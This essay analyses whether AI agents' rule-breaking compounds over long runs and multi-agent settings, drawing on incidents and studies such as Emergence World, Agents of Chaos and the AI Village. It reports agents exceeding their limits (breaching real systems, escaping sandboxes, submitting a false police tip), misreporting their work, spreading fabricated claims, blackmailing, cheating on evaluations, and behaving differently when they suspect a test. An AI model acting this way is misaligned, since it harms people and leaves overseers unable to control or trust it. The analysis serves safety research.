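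Anthropic reported more serious failures on July 30, 2026. Claude models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that they had no internet access. Anthropic's preliminary view is that they may have interpreted signs of a real connection in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic now advises its testing partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable, because agents often look outside the permitted scope when a target is offline or a task is impossible. In the formula above, this means making sure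 that g is not zero.

A review published in October found milder cases on ordinary websites, some belonging to government agencies. Claude models had exploited simple coding flaws, submitted forms, and got around fees and other limits, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", which it defines as working around a restriction instead of stopping when the model cannot complete a task as given. The definition appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

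The best-known case from the review does not fit that definition well. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form and claimed it might have seen someone matching a description. Its instructions ruled out creating accounts or submitting anything destructive but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). Nothing seems to have blocked the agent. It should never have set itself this task, but a model less inclined to persist might also have set and completed it.

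### A growing tendency, or more chances?

Most of these incidents can be explained without compounding. An agent that rarely gives up will eventually try something forbidden, even if the risk on each attempt stays small and constant. This is consistent with OpenAI's comparison with earlier models, which stopped at the obstacle.

The results of Unfinished-Bench provide a rough check on whether persistence makes each action riskier. Persistence raised the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41, an increase of 86%. Violations of user-stated rules rose by 81% and violations of document rules by 35%. If each action had become riskier, violations should have risen faster than tool calls, but they rose more slowly. The check is crude because a run counts only once however many rules the agent breaks in it, and because some of the extra calls may have come after the violation.

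Extra chances don't fully explain the effect either. Of the 439 cases in which an agent broke a rule only with persistence, half occurred before the harness had sent any reminder. Lee and colleagues also tried sending the agent back with a notice that contained no instruction to continue. For 23 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position, this made no significant difference compared with letting the agent stop. The instruction to continue therefore accounted for most of the effect. It may have made agents less likely to give up, or more likely to break a rule on each attempt, but the published results don't separate these two explanations.

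A third process can look like compounding. An agent might have nine permitted ideas and one forbidden one, and try them in random order without ever repeating a failure or giving up. If the permitted ideas keep failing, the chance that its next idea is the forbidden one starts at 1 in 10, reaches 1 in 2 when one permitted idea remains, and then becomes certain. The risk rises because the agent runs out of permitted ideas, not because an earlier violation made another more likely. A fresh context would not fix this, because the agent would work through the same ideas again.

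This may be part of what happened when an OpenAI agent broke out of a security test in the summer of 2026 and breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lee and colleagues, citing OpenAI's technical report, describe agents that rarely abandoned a task and turned increasingly to forbidden methods when they could not solve it. Anita Gurumurthy, director of IT for Change, told The Indian Express that the agent had drifted from its original task and become fixated on a different problem. Her description implies a change of goal, but breaking into a system can also be a step towards the original goal, and an observer who sees only the break-in cannot tell which it was.

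Researchers could test whether one workaround leads to another by letting an agent break a rule to get past an obstacle, then giving it an unrelated task with a new obstacle. A control group would face the second obstacle after a first task that went smoothly. If the first group broke more rules on the second task, the earlier violation would have made a later one more likely. None of the published incidents provides this comparison. For now, the evidence for compounding through incentives is stronger for agents that receive praise or a score during the run, as in the rewritten posts and Shao and colleagues' simulated service desk, than for agents that face an obstacle.

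### Actions that cannot be undone

An agent with tools acts on its wrong answers directly, whereas a chatbot leaves a person to decide whether to act on them. The agent's changes to the world remain after it corrects itself or the operator deletes its memory.

OpenAI closed the unauthorised contest submission quickly, but other participants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cited the method, including one from an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 that had found the submission and built on it. This did no obvious harm, and the other contestants may have been glad of it. But if the submission had contained a password or a customer list, closing it would not have stopped that information from spreading either.

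Some of the simulated violations in Unfinished-Bench would have been similarly hard to reverse. One agent published a status update without the required approval, which notified 6,412 email subscribers, and then reported that the update was still a draft. Another revoked a security certificate that nine services relied on, and all nine failed. A new certificate would restore the services but not the work that people lost during the outage.

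The faster an agent acts, the more harm it can do before someone notices. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a case from Leeron Walter, a vice president at the monitoring company Teramind, in which an American retailer's AI system emailed false refund and cancellation notices to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. A mistake in the instructions caused this, not an incentive. The system sent about 3,000 emails an hour, so a manager who checked once a day would have found the error only after it had finished. Claude submitted the false police tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later. At 200 steps a day, the refund agent would take 14,400 steps in that time.

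Actions that are hard to undo can even create a bias where none existed. Without its bias of 20 cents, the agent in the earlier example is equally likely to pay €10 too much or €10 too little for damaged goods. Suppose that one in ten underpaid customers complains and receives the missing €10, while no overpaid customer sends money back. Of every 100 decisions, 50 then cost the retailer €10 extra and 45 save it €10. The retailer loses an average of 50 cents per decision, or €3,000 over 6,000 decisions.

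## What long runs of several agents have shown

Mistakes can also pass from one agent to another. Suppose the retailer's 1,000 refund agents share one set of notes, and an unauthorised refund leaves a note that doubles a reader's rate of slips per step for 5,000 steps. The note causes 0.5 further slips on average if one agent reads it, and 500 if all 1,000 do. With all of them reading it, each slip would cause fewer than one more only if the note raised the rate by less than 0.2%. This overstates the danger, because agents don't read every note and the tenth bad note probably does less harm than the first. Corrections also spread through shared notes.

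Researchers have run groups of agents for weeks or months in a simulated town, in a laboratory with real email accounts, and on the open internet.

### Emergence World

Akkil and colleagues built a simulated town called Emergence World and ran five copies of it for 15 days, each with ten agents. In four of the towns, a single model drove all ten agents. The fifth had two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents. Every town had the same map of more than 40 places, the same tools, of which there were more than 120, and the same ten roles, such as conflict mediator and resource strategist. Every town also had the same rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

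Each agent had an automatic log of events, a diary it wrote itself and a record of its relationships with the others. It lost energy constantly and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved the credits. Agents could also pass laws, create tools or expel a member if 70% of them agreed.

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Course of the run |
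|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | Agents made 58 proposals, and 98% of votes were in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Crimes were still rising on the last day |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | All agents died within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | Agents neglected to keep themselves alive and died within seven days |
| All four | 352 or 237 | 3 | Crimes rose steeply, then levelled off |

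The crimes are punches, thefts and arsons that succeeded. Akkil and colleagues report 352 for the mixed town in a company blog post, but the breakdown by agent in their paper adds up to 237, and they don't explain the difference. The paper also gives 28 arsons for one agent, Flora, in a table and 56 in the text. The mixed town ranks second for crimes with either total, but its exact numbers are unreliable.

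Crime counts also don't account for how active each group was. GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes because they did very little before they died. They broke rules in 0.4% of their actions, the same rate as the Grok agents in the mixed town.

The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. A language model screened every action for deception, and the researchers checked what it flagged against the town's records. They confirmed 18 deceptions in the Claude town, 12 in the mixed town, five in the Gemini town and four in the Grok town. In nearly all of the Claude town's cases, an agent told others that it had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent it one, when the ledger showed it had credits to spend. A plea sent to five neighbours counts as five deceptions, so there were far fewer separate lies. The Claude town also had ten agents running to the end, while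 the Grok town's four deceptions came in about four days, so the two towns had similar numbers per day.

Another 11 flagged messages in the Claude town came from experiments the agents had announced, in which they spread false claims to see who would believe them. Akkil and colleagues left these out of the 18 because whether they count depends on the definition used.

### Did the crimes compound?

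Akkil and colleagues write that small differences on the first day grew into qualitatively different behaviour by the second week. Their comparison cannot establish this, because the towns ran on different models throughout, so the differences between them were never small. Repeated runs of the same town would be a better test, because they start out identical and some should end up very different from the others if small differences compound. The team did run each configuration several times and reports that the overall course was consistent, which counts against the claim.

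In the Gemini town, the total number of crimes grew in nearly a straight line, by an average of 46 a day. A constant rate produces a straight line, so this is clearer evidence of accumulation than of compounding. Feedback is still possible, because the line would look the same whether the agents committed 46 unprovoked crimes a day or committed 23 that each led, on average, to one more through quick revenge. The line would bend upwards if the effect of each crime built up over many days, or if each crime directly caused more than one other.

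The logs from the Grok town record acts of revenge. Within hours of the start, an agent called Blackbox punched one called Anchor, and Anchor punched back within the same minute. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. By the end of the first day, five agents had broken rules. Some of these acts clearly prompted others, so there was some compounding, but the researchers did not measure how many of the 183 crimes it explains. They released the logs, so others could check how often agents committed crimes soon after becoming victims.

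A few figures suggest that crime rates rose over time. In the Gemini town, the screening model flagged about 37 actions a day for the first eight days and about 80 a day after that. But it also flagged failed attempts and entries in which agents only mentioned old crimes, and agents have more old crimes to mention as a run goes on. In the mixed town, Flora burned 3 buildings on day 4 and 12 on day 12, which is a real escalation, though by a single agent.

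In the Claude town, the screening model flagged no messages as lies in the first nine days and 29 in the last eight. According to the researchers, these came from about six episodes. If each episode were equally likely to fall on any of the 17 days, the chance that all six would fall in the last eight is about 1%. The agents may have learned to lie from one another, or credits may have become scarcer. The town's laws rewarded attempts to test claims, which might explain the experiments. Nobody has tested these explanations, and the pattern is one of many that a reader could pick out of the data afterwards.

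Crime in the mixed town levelled off, which the paper suggests could be a sign of growing restraint. The blog post gives a simpler explanation, which is that seven of the ten agents died. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, had committed 91% of the crimes, and Mira had cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

Akkil and colleagues also take different positions in the paper and the blog post on whether an operator could intervene in time. In the paper, they argue that early warning looks feasible because the towns had visibly diverged within a week. In the blog post, they warn that sudden tipping points could make monitoring too slow. Neither claim has much evidence to support it. Telling Grok from Claude within a week is easier than predicting when a well-behaved group will change, and a week of watching the Claude town would have given no hint of the lies. In the mixed town, flagged actions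 rose from 43 one day to 162 the next and fell back to 44 the day after, so a jump that might have looked like a tipping point did not last.

### Did Claude agents learn bad norms?

The result that drew the most attention is that Claude agents broke no rules when grouped only with each other, but broke some when grouped with agents running on other models. Akkil and colleagues suggest in the blog post that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, which they call "normative drift" in the paper.

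The evidence is three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade, in a single episode. Flora had burned Kade's home twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Lovely, the other Claude agent, broke no rules. Kade took credits only from Flora, whereas an agent that had learned a norm of stealing would presumably steal from others too. There was no arson in the Claude town, so agents there had no such reason to retaliate.

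The change in rate is also too small to establish anything. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and 1,826 in the Claude town. If such an episode was equally likely at every action in both towns, a single episode would still have had a 69% chance of occurring in the mixed town.

Grok agents changed much more, and in the other direction. They broke rules in 4.6% of their actions among themselves but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. They committed ten violations in 2,277 actions there, compared with about 105 expected at the higher rate. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the influence of better-behaved neighbours. But the rate could also have fallen without any change in norms, because neighbours that don't retaliate would end the chains of revenge seen in the Grok town.

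The agents' roles complicate both comparisons. In the Grok town, the early fights involved the agents playing Flora and Anchor, but in the mixed town Gemini played both roles. Gemini's Flora broke rules in 7.8% of its actions and Gemini's Anchor in 0.6%, so role or circumstance evidently affects how the same model behaves. The researchers would have to rotate the models through the roles to separate the effect of an agent's role from the effect of the other agents around it.

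Other work gives better evidence that agents influence one another. Using controlled comparisons, *Inherited Goal Drift* found that newer models continued to drift after receiving a weaker agent's history. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* reports that, across repeated trials, agents frequently conformed or coordinated in ways that resembled collusion, in settings that included competition over resources and group decisions. But agents don't always adopt their neighbours' behaviour. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind paper in which 100 agents working on mathematics problems divided into cheaters and non-cheaters.

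### How far the town's results carry over

Emergence World made crime unusually easy. Agents had ready-made tools for punching, theft and arson, which the software could have blocked. The prompt listed punching and intimidating others as ways to raise "influence", one of the agents' basic needs, but also described violence as criminal. The description of the arson tool reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Blackbox's role included the line "Take what you can", and Anchor's role recommended physical confrontations. Some of the crimes may therefore be role-play. A refund agent isn't encouraged to commit crimes in this way, so the crime rates are weak evidence of how often it would break a rule.

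The reported figures come from one run per town. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models, such as Flash and mini versions, to limit the cost of running ten agents for 15 days. They acknowledge that flagship models might behave differently, and they make no causal claims about the models.

The company sells agents and the systems that coordinate them, as Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* notes, so it has a commercial interest in how people read the results. The experiment didn't test the formal verification that its chief executive recommends. Replacing Gemini with Claude cut the number of crimes from 683 to zero while the tools, memory and rules stayed the same, which supports work on the base model at least as much as work on the system. But a retailer that picks a good model can't control which models its suppliers and customers use,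 and in the mixed town Claude's good conduct did not stop Flora from burning down Kade's home.

Emergence ran a 16-day follow-up in September 2026, with seven towns and staged shocks such as phishing attacks. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents accepted false information from one another without checking it and voted to "kill" one of the agents. *Нова притеснителна симулация*, a Bulgarian news report from Actualno, reports that the all-Grok town again ended on the fourth day, because its agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy. This second collapse is more evidence that the model shapes the outcome.

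The agents' language also changed in every town. GPT-5.5 agents dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while Gemini 3.5 Flash agents' messages became wordy and full of jargon. This is drift in the strict sense, and it could make agents harder to monitor. Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, said the agents were clearly trying to be less transparent, but also said the company did not know why they communicated this way. Agents that talk mostly to one another might develop shorthand without trying to hide anything.

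### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents amid the confusion of real email, real software and people with their own aims, which is hard to reproduce in a simulation. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. They could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. Over two weeks in February, 20 AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

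The researchers often succeeded. An agent called Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails after the stranger claimed to be in a hurry. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a social security number but disclosed it when asked for the whole email that contained it. Ash also reset its email program to protect a secret someone had given it. The reset cut off Ash's access to the account but left the secret on the mail server.

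Some failures began with a small omission. An agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept replying to messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. When asked to monitor a file, the agent Ash started two background programs that would run forever and reported the job complete. Over a long run, problems like these accumulate even if they arise at a constant rate.

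The study also shows that people watching agents can mistake prompted messages for a feedback loop. Two agents, Ash and Flux, seemed to have entered an endless exchange of messages, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to create a real loop by telling each agent to answer whatever the other posted. The agents kept going for about an hour, designed a protocol for working together, and stopped on their own.

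Information also left the laboratory when Ash described the email incident on Moltbook, the social network for agents. The next day, outside acquaintances told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password, which Ash had not done. A false account had spread between agents with different owners, and neither owner could have corrected it in both places.

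Shapira and colleagues list the spread of unsafe practices between agents among their findings, but they set out to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) goes further and interprets the study as an early example of collective behaviour that adapts while the models' weights stay fixed. But people initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for instructions even when told to act alone. The study therefore involved less than two weeks of autonomous work, although the agents ran for that long, and it offers little evidence about slow drift. Several people could also use the same agent, contrary to the software's security advice.

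### The AI Village

The longest of these projects is the AI Village, which the research group AI Digest has run since April 2025. Each agent has a computer, internet access, a memory file and access to a group chat, and the organisers set a new goal every few weeks. The project began with four agents working two hours a day. By 2026 it had 27 working eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

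False beliefs spread easily among the agents in the AI Village. While they were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Tekofsky recounts in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that every other agent came to believe the list was real, and that they lost more than eight hours to it. The Village's organisers eventually removed o3 because it kept spreading false information.

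AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes the clearest case of compounding, in which a false claim about a charity grew over dozens of emails. Claude Opus 4.1 had built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only one charity, Heifer International, replied. It declined twice, once in a reply to Opus 4.1 and once in a reply to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity must have reviewed the tool in order to decline it, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". The agents went on to claim that the charity had found the tool valuable, then that it had adopted it, and finally that it was "deploying globally".

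Opus 4.1 made the last of these claims while its memory still contained a note of the rejection. Kozobarich adds that the agents saved the supposed endorsement to memory as something to include in all future outreach. Each exaggeration therefore became the starting point for the next, as in the refund agent's notes, except that here several agents added to the same story.

A second batch of emails makes the cause less certain. When the agents promoted a word game to journalists, most of the Claude agents began inventing facts after five to ten emails, and Sonnet 4.5 did so from its first. No agent had started a false rumour this time, so a rumour was not necessary for this to happen. The agents may have been building on their own earlier emails, or they may have run out of true things to say that sounded impressive. Gemini 2.5 Pro's seven emails were all truthful, so the base model again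 made a difference, although Gemini might also have invented facts if it had sent as many emails as the Claude agents.

Deliberate lies were rare. When AI Village published its account of the emails, its staff had watched the agents for hundreds of hours without noticing one state an intention to lie and then lie. Tekofsky reports that a later review of 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning found 64 such cases, or about one in 1,700. At that rate, it is unsurprising that staff noticed none. The review would miss the exaggerations about the charity, because the agents wrote them without stating any intention to deceive.

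Memory made some errors worse without any influence from other agents. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes how Gemini 3.1 noticed that agents on a message board were mostly talking to themselves, so it listed some discussions to avoid. When it later condensed its memory, this sensible note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". Tekofsky also jokes that a newcomer, Kimi K2.6, seemed to pick up every bad habit in the group within days, including spamming message boards. Kimi might have behaved the same way without the group.

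Agreement among agents can also override good evidence. In a game in which some agents were secretly saboteurs, Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the chat that it was one and then denied having said so. Another agent presented the log, but by the end of the day the group had begun to doubt its records. Kozobarich also describes agents that searched all day for a document that one of them had imagined. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents thought they were being deceived, and they were later praised in a history of the Village for trusting their shared experience. An operator who corrects such a group also has to correct its records.

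Agents in a group can also learn skills from one another. AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* reports that only Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 managed to deceive the group in the sabotage game, both on their second try, after learning from their own attempts and those of others. This shows that a group can make an agent better at something its operator may not want, though it does not show that the agents became more dishonest, since the rules of the game permitted deception.

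Shared notes often had less influence than the calculation with 1,000 readers assumes. According to Kozobarich, Village agents write guides that newcomers never see and list lessons that they later have to relearn. The charity's endorsement spread because it was in the chat and in memory files that the harness loads automatically. The material that the harness loads into every agent's context therefore deserves more scrutiny than the rest of the retailer's archive.

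Models in the Village also improved quickly. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 had not repeated o3's habits of inventing resources and abandoning goals for spreadsheets, and that agents in late 2025 generally told the truth more often and stayed on task longer than those from early 2025. She also found that a single agent working alone on one of the Village's goals was typically about as effective as the whole Village. A retailer whose agents can work without communicating may therefore lose little by removing communication between them.

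These comparisons are informal. Each model runs as a single copy with one memory, so nobody can tell a trait of the model from an accident of its history. People also intervened often, by nudging idle agents, banning unsolicited emails and removing disruptive agents. Researchers can find failures in live settings that nobody thought to simulate, but they can rarely test what would have happened otherwise. One exception was a contest to play as many games as possible. In the Village, agents copied one another's choice of game. When the organisers repeated the contest without the shared chat, each agent stayed with the first game it found.

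### How to separate compounding from a constant rate

Emergence World could properly test whether one theft leads to others, because its software can start many identical towns. Researchers could save a town on day 5 and run many copies of it. In half the copies, a scripted agent would steal from a neighbour, and in the other half it would do something harmless. If thefts accumulate at a constant rate, the other agents will steal equally often in both groups. If thefts compound, the other agents will steal more often after the planted theft, and the difference in thefts per town estimates how many further thefts one theft causes.

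The researchers should count revenge against the thief separately from thefts by bystanders from uninvolved agents. An increase in thefts by bystanders would be evidence that a norm had spread. The researchers could also run another group of towns in which they wipe the agents' memories every night but leave the town itself unchanged. If the effect of the planted theft disappeared by the next morning, that would mean memory had carried it.

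Agents in the same town influence one another, so the sample size is the number of towns, not actions. If repeated runs of the same town typically differ by 30% in thefts, the researchers would need about 17 towns in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 30% rise. Claude agents would be harder to study because they steal so rarely. Even if every action were independent, detecting a doubling from Kade and Lovely's 4 violations in 10,000 actions would take about 59,000 actions in each group, seven times as many as the two agents took in the mixed town. The lies about credits were more common, so they would be a better behaviour to plant.

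The retailer could extend its planted-error test in the same way, by running many small groups of refund agents and putting a note of an unauthorised refund in the shared memory of half the groups. Before connecting all 1,000 agents to the same notes, it would know how much one bad precedent affects later refunds.

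## How far a better base model would solve the problem

When a developer lowers a base model's per-step rate, the rate falls for every agent that runs on that model, including in situations no engineer foresaw. Gates have a narrower reach. Suppose the retailer's engineers write gates that stop 80% of the refund agent's unauthorised refunds. The other 20% come from kinds of claim nobody thought of, so those refunds go out unless the model declines them. The table compares these gates with a model whose rate is 12.6 times lower, a factor taken from a recent test of a different behaviour.

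| Change | Expected unauthorised refunds per month (1,000 agents) |
|---|---|
| None | 600 |
| Gates that stop 80% | 120 |
| A model with a rate 12.6 times lower | 48 |
| Both | 10 |

A better model can also weaken compounding. Training can reduce m in the formula np / (1 − m), where m is the number of further slips each slip causes. Reasoning reduced it in the running sum. If m fell from 0.8 to 0.5 while p fell 12.6-fold, the expected total would drop from 3 slips per run to about 0.1.

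### What training has achieved

The factor of 12.6 comes from Anthropic's tests of its Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate an agent. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 came only five months after Mythos 5.

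In the earlier formula for a task with no permitted solution, the share of runs that end in a broken rule depends on v/q, where v is the chance of breaking a rule on each attempt and q is the chance of giving up. A fall from 39% to 3.1% means that v/q fell about 20-fold. The test doesn't show whether Mythos 5.2 tried to escape less often or gave up sooner. If it gave up sooner, an operator would lose some useful work on hard but solvable tasks.

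These rates also describe tasks that invite a violation. Violations were much rarer in Anthropic's own daily use, where it found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single model outputs) it monitored. A rate just under 0.01% would match the refund agent's, so an agent that produces thousands of completions a month could still work around these safeguards about as often as the refund agent overpays.

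Some training works far beyond the situations it covers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data. They then compared how often each copy blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to pursue its goal in staged dilemmas.

| Training data | Amount | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
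| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the advice conversations, the AI had no tools and faced no dilemma itself. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely imitated the test, and the resulting model also had the best overall score on a broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude.

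Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came from a gap in training. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chat. When one of these models acted as an agent, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Anthropic's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a further experiment, the benefits of such documents survived later reinforcement learning.

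### Lower rates and longer runs

Longer runs can cancel out a lower rate of unwanted acts per step, and runs are getting longer. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* describes a demonstration in which more than 1,000 agents spent eight days writing, testing and reviewing code for an operating system. Even at the refund agent's pace of 200 steps a day, 1,000 agents would take 1.6 million steps in eight days. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 160 unwanted acts, and a rate 12.6 times lower would produce about 13.

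But a run that is twice as long usually gets more done. If the refund agent handles twice as many claims at half the error rate, the retailer loses the same amount in total and half as much per claim. That is a good result if each loss is small, but a worse one if a single act could do enormous damage. A retailer that could not survive the publication of its customer database has to limit the total chance of a leak, however much work the agents complete.

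Training for persistence can cancel an improvement even if the retailer assigns no extra work. In the earlier example of a blocked task, the persistent agent broke a rule in half its runs. If its chance of breaking a rule on each attempt fell 12.6-fold and nothing else changed, it would break a rule in about 7% of runs. If developers also made it 12.6 times less likely to give up on each attempt, the share would return to 50%. Per-attempt rates alone would not show this, so developers need to test complete runs on tasks that the agent cannot finish without breaking a rule.

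### Does the training carry over?

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, often generalises poorly. Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, for example, training on imitations of the staged dilemmas lowered the rate of harmful choices in those dilemmas but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Anthropic had used such training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods.

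A model can also improve on one measure while getting worse on another. Mythos 5.1 left the sandbox about half as often as Mythos 5, but Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more willing to assert things it knew to be false when asked to in a system prompt. That is worrying in an agent that answers customers, and a sandbox test would not detect it.

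Greater capability alone does not make a model behave better. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). More capable models cheated neither more nor less often, and AISI attributes the differences between models mainly to training and alignment. A retailer that only waits for smarter models may therefore see no less cheating. But the same finding suggests that developers can reduce it, and AISI calls training models not to cheat "a more fundamental fix" than detection, according to National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They “Cheat”*.

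Researchers are also learning what makes training carry over. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about their intended values before alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on what they had read. Anthropic has begun to automate the search for better methods. The German article *Alignment sofort automatisiert* reports that Anthropic's system reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour it targeted without making the models less capable. Each improvement was on a benchmark for that misbehaviour, so the result doesn't show how far the training carries over.

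Training cannot teach a model a policy that the retailer writes afterwards, however well it generalises. This is why compaction damaged company rules much more than general norms in Chen's tests.

### When a model suspects a test

A low rate in testing is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way in use. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

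Suppose that Mythos 5.2 was equally suspicious in Anthropic's sandbox and escaped only when it suspected nothing. All its escapes would then fall within the 4% of scenarios where it had no suspicion, and its overall escape rate of 3.1% would mean a rate of 78% in those scenarios. This is the most pessimistic reading of the figures. The results for Claude Opus 5.5 are evidence against it, because that model voiced suspicion less often but escaped at almost the same overall rate, 3.3%. Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In Anthropic's security tests that reached real systems, the models may have done harm because they believed they were in a simulation.

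Models do not always say when they suspect they are being tested. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, researchers who examined Mythos's internal activity found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any trace in its written reasoning. The overview also says that Apollo Research saw so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic now bases some tests on real internal transcripts to make them more realistic, but does not consider this enough, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

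When a model suspects it is being tested, its per-step rate is harder to measure, but training can still lower that rate. Figures from real use, such as Anthropic's 0.01%, are less affected, although they include only what monitors catch. Testing the whole system has the same problem, because the system contains the same model.

Even an accurate test describes an agent only at the time of the test. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that agents able to alter how they learn must also remain correctable. Such an agent might keep passing tests while human feedback had less and less effect on it. Their evidence is a small synthetic study. The refund agent can rewrite its notes and scripts, which the retailer can delete, but not its model's weights, so this argument matters more for future systems.

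### Failures outside the model

Some failures start outside the model. Suppose the retailer's payment tool sends a refund again if the bank does not confirm it within a minute, and the agent has instructions to retry any refund that has not gone through. Each rule is sensible by itself, but when the bank is slow, the customer may receive the money twice. Lowering the model's rate of unauthorised refunds would not prevent this, because the agent is following its instructions. A more capable model might check the account before retrying, but engineers can fix the problem more reliably by giving each refund a unique number that the bank accepts only once.

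Permissions are harder to separate from the model's conduct. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which AISI gave agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real people and systems outside their task. The access made this possible, but it wasn't the only cause, because in most runs the agents didn't misuse it. AISI has since restricted internet access more tightly, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests.

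In an earlier AISI test that a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. Better alignment might have prevented the attempt, but secure infrastructure kept it from doing damage. AISI concluded that the attempt could have succeeded if that infrastructure had been less secure.

People also disagree about which part to blame. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic attributed its models' attacks on outside systems to "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals" in a letter to Congress, and later walked this back. An incident can require both a connection that should not have existed and a model that exploits it. Fixing either one would then prevent the harm, so a system fault is a poor argument against improving the model.

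### What the impossibility theorems prove

In arguing that training and filtering cannot guarantee safety, Akkil and colleagues rely on several theoretical results, chiefly one by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Wolf and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

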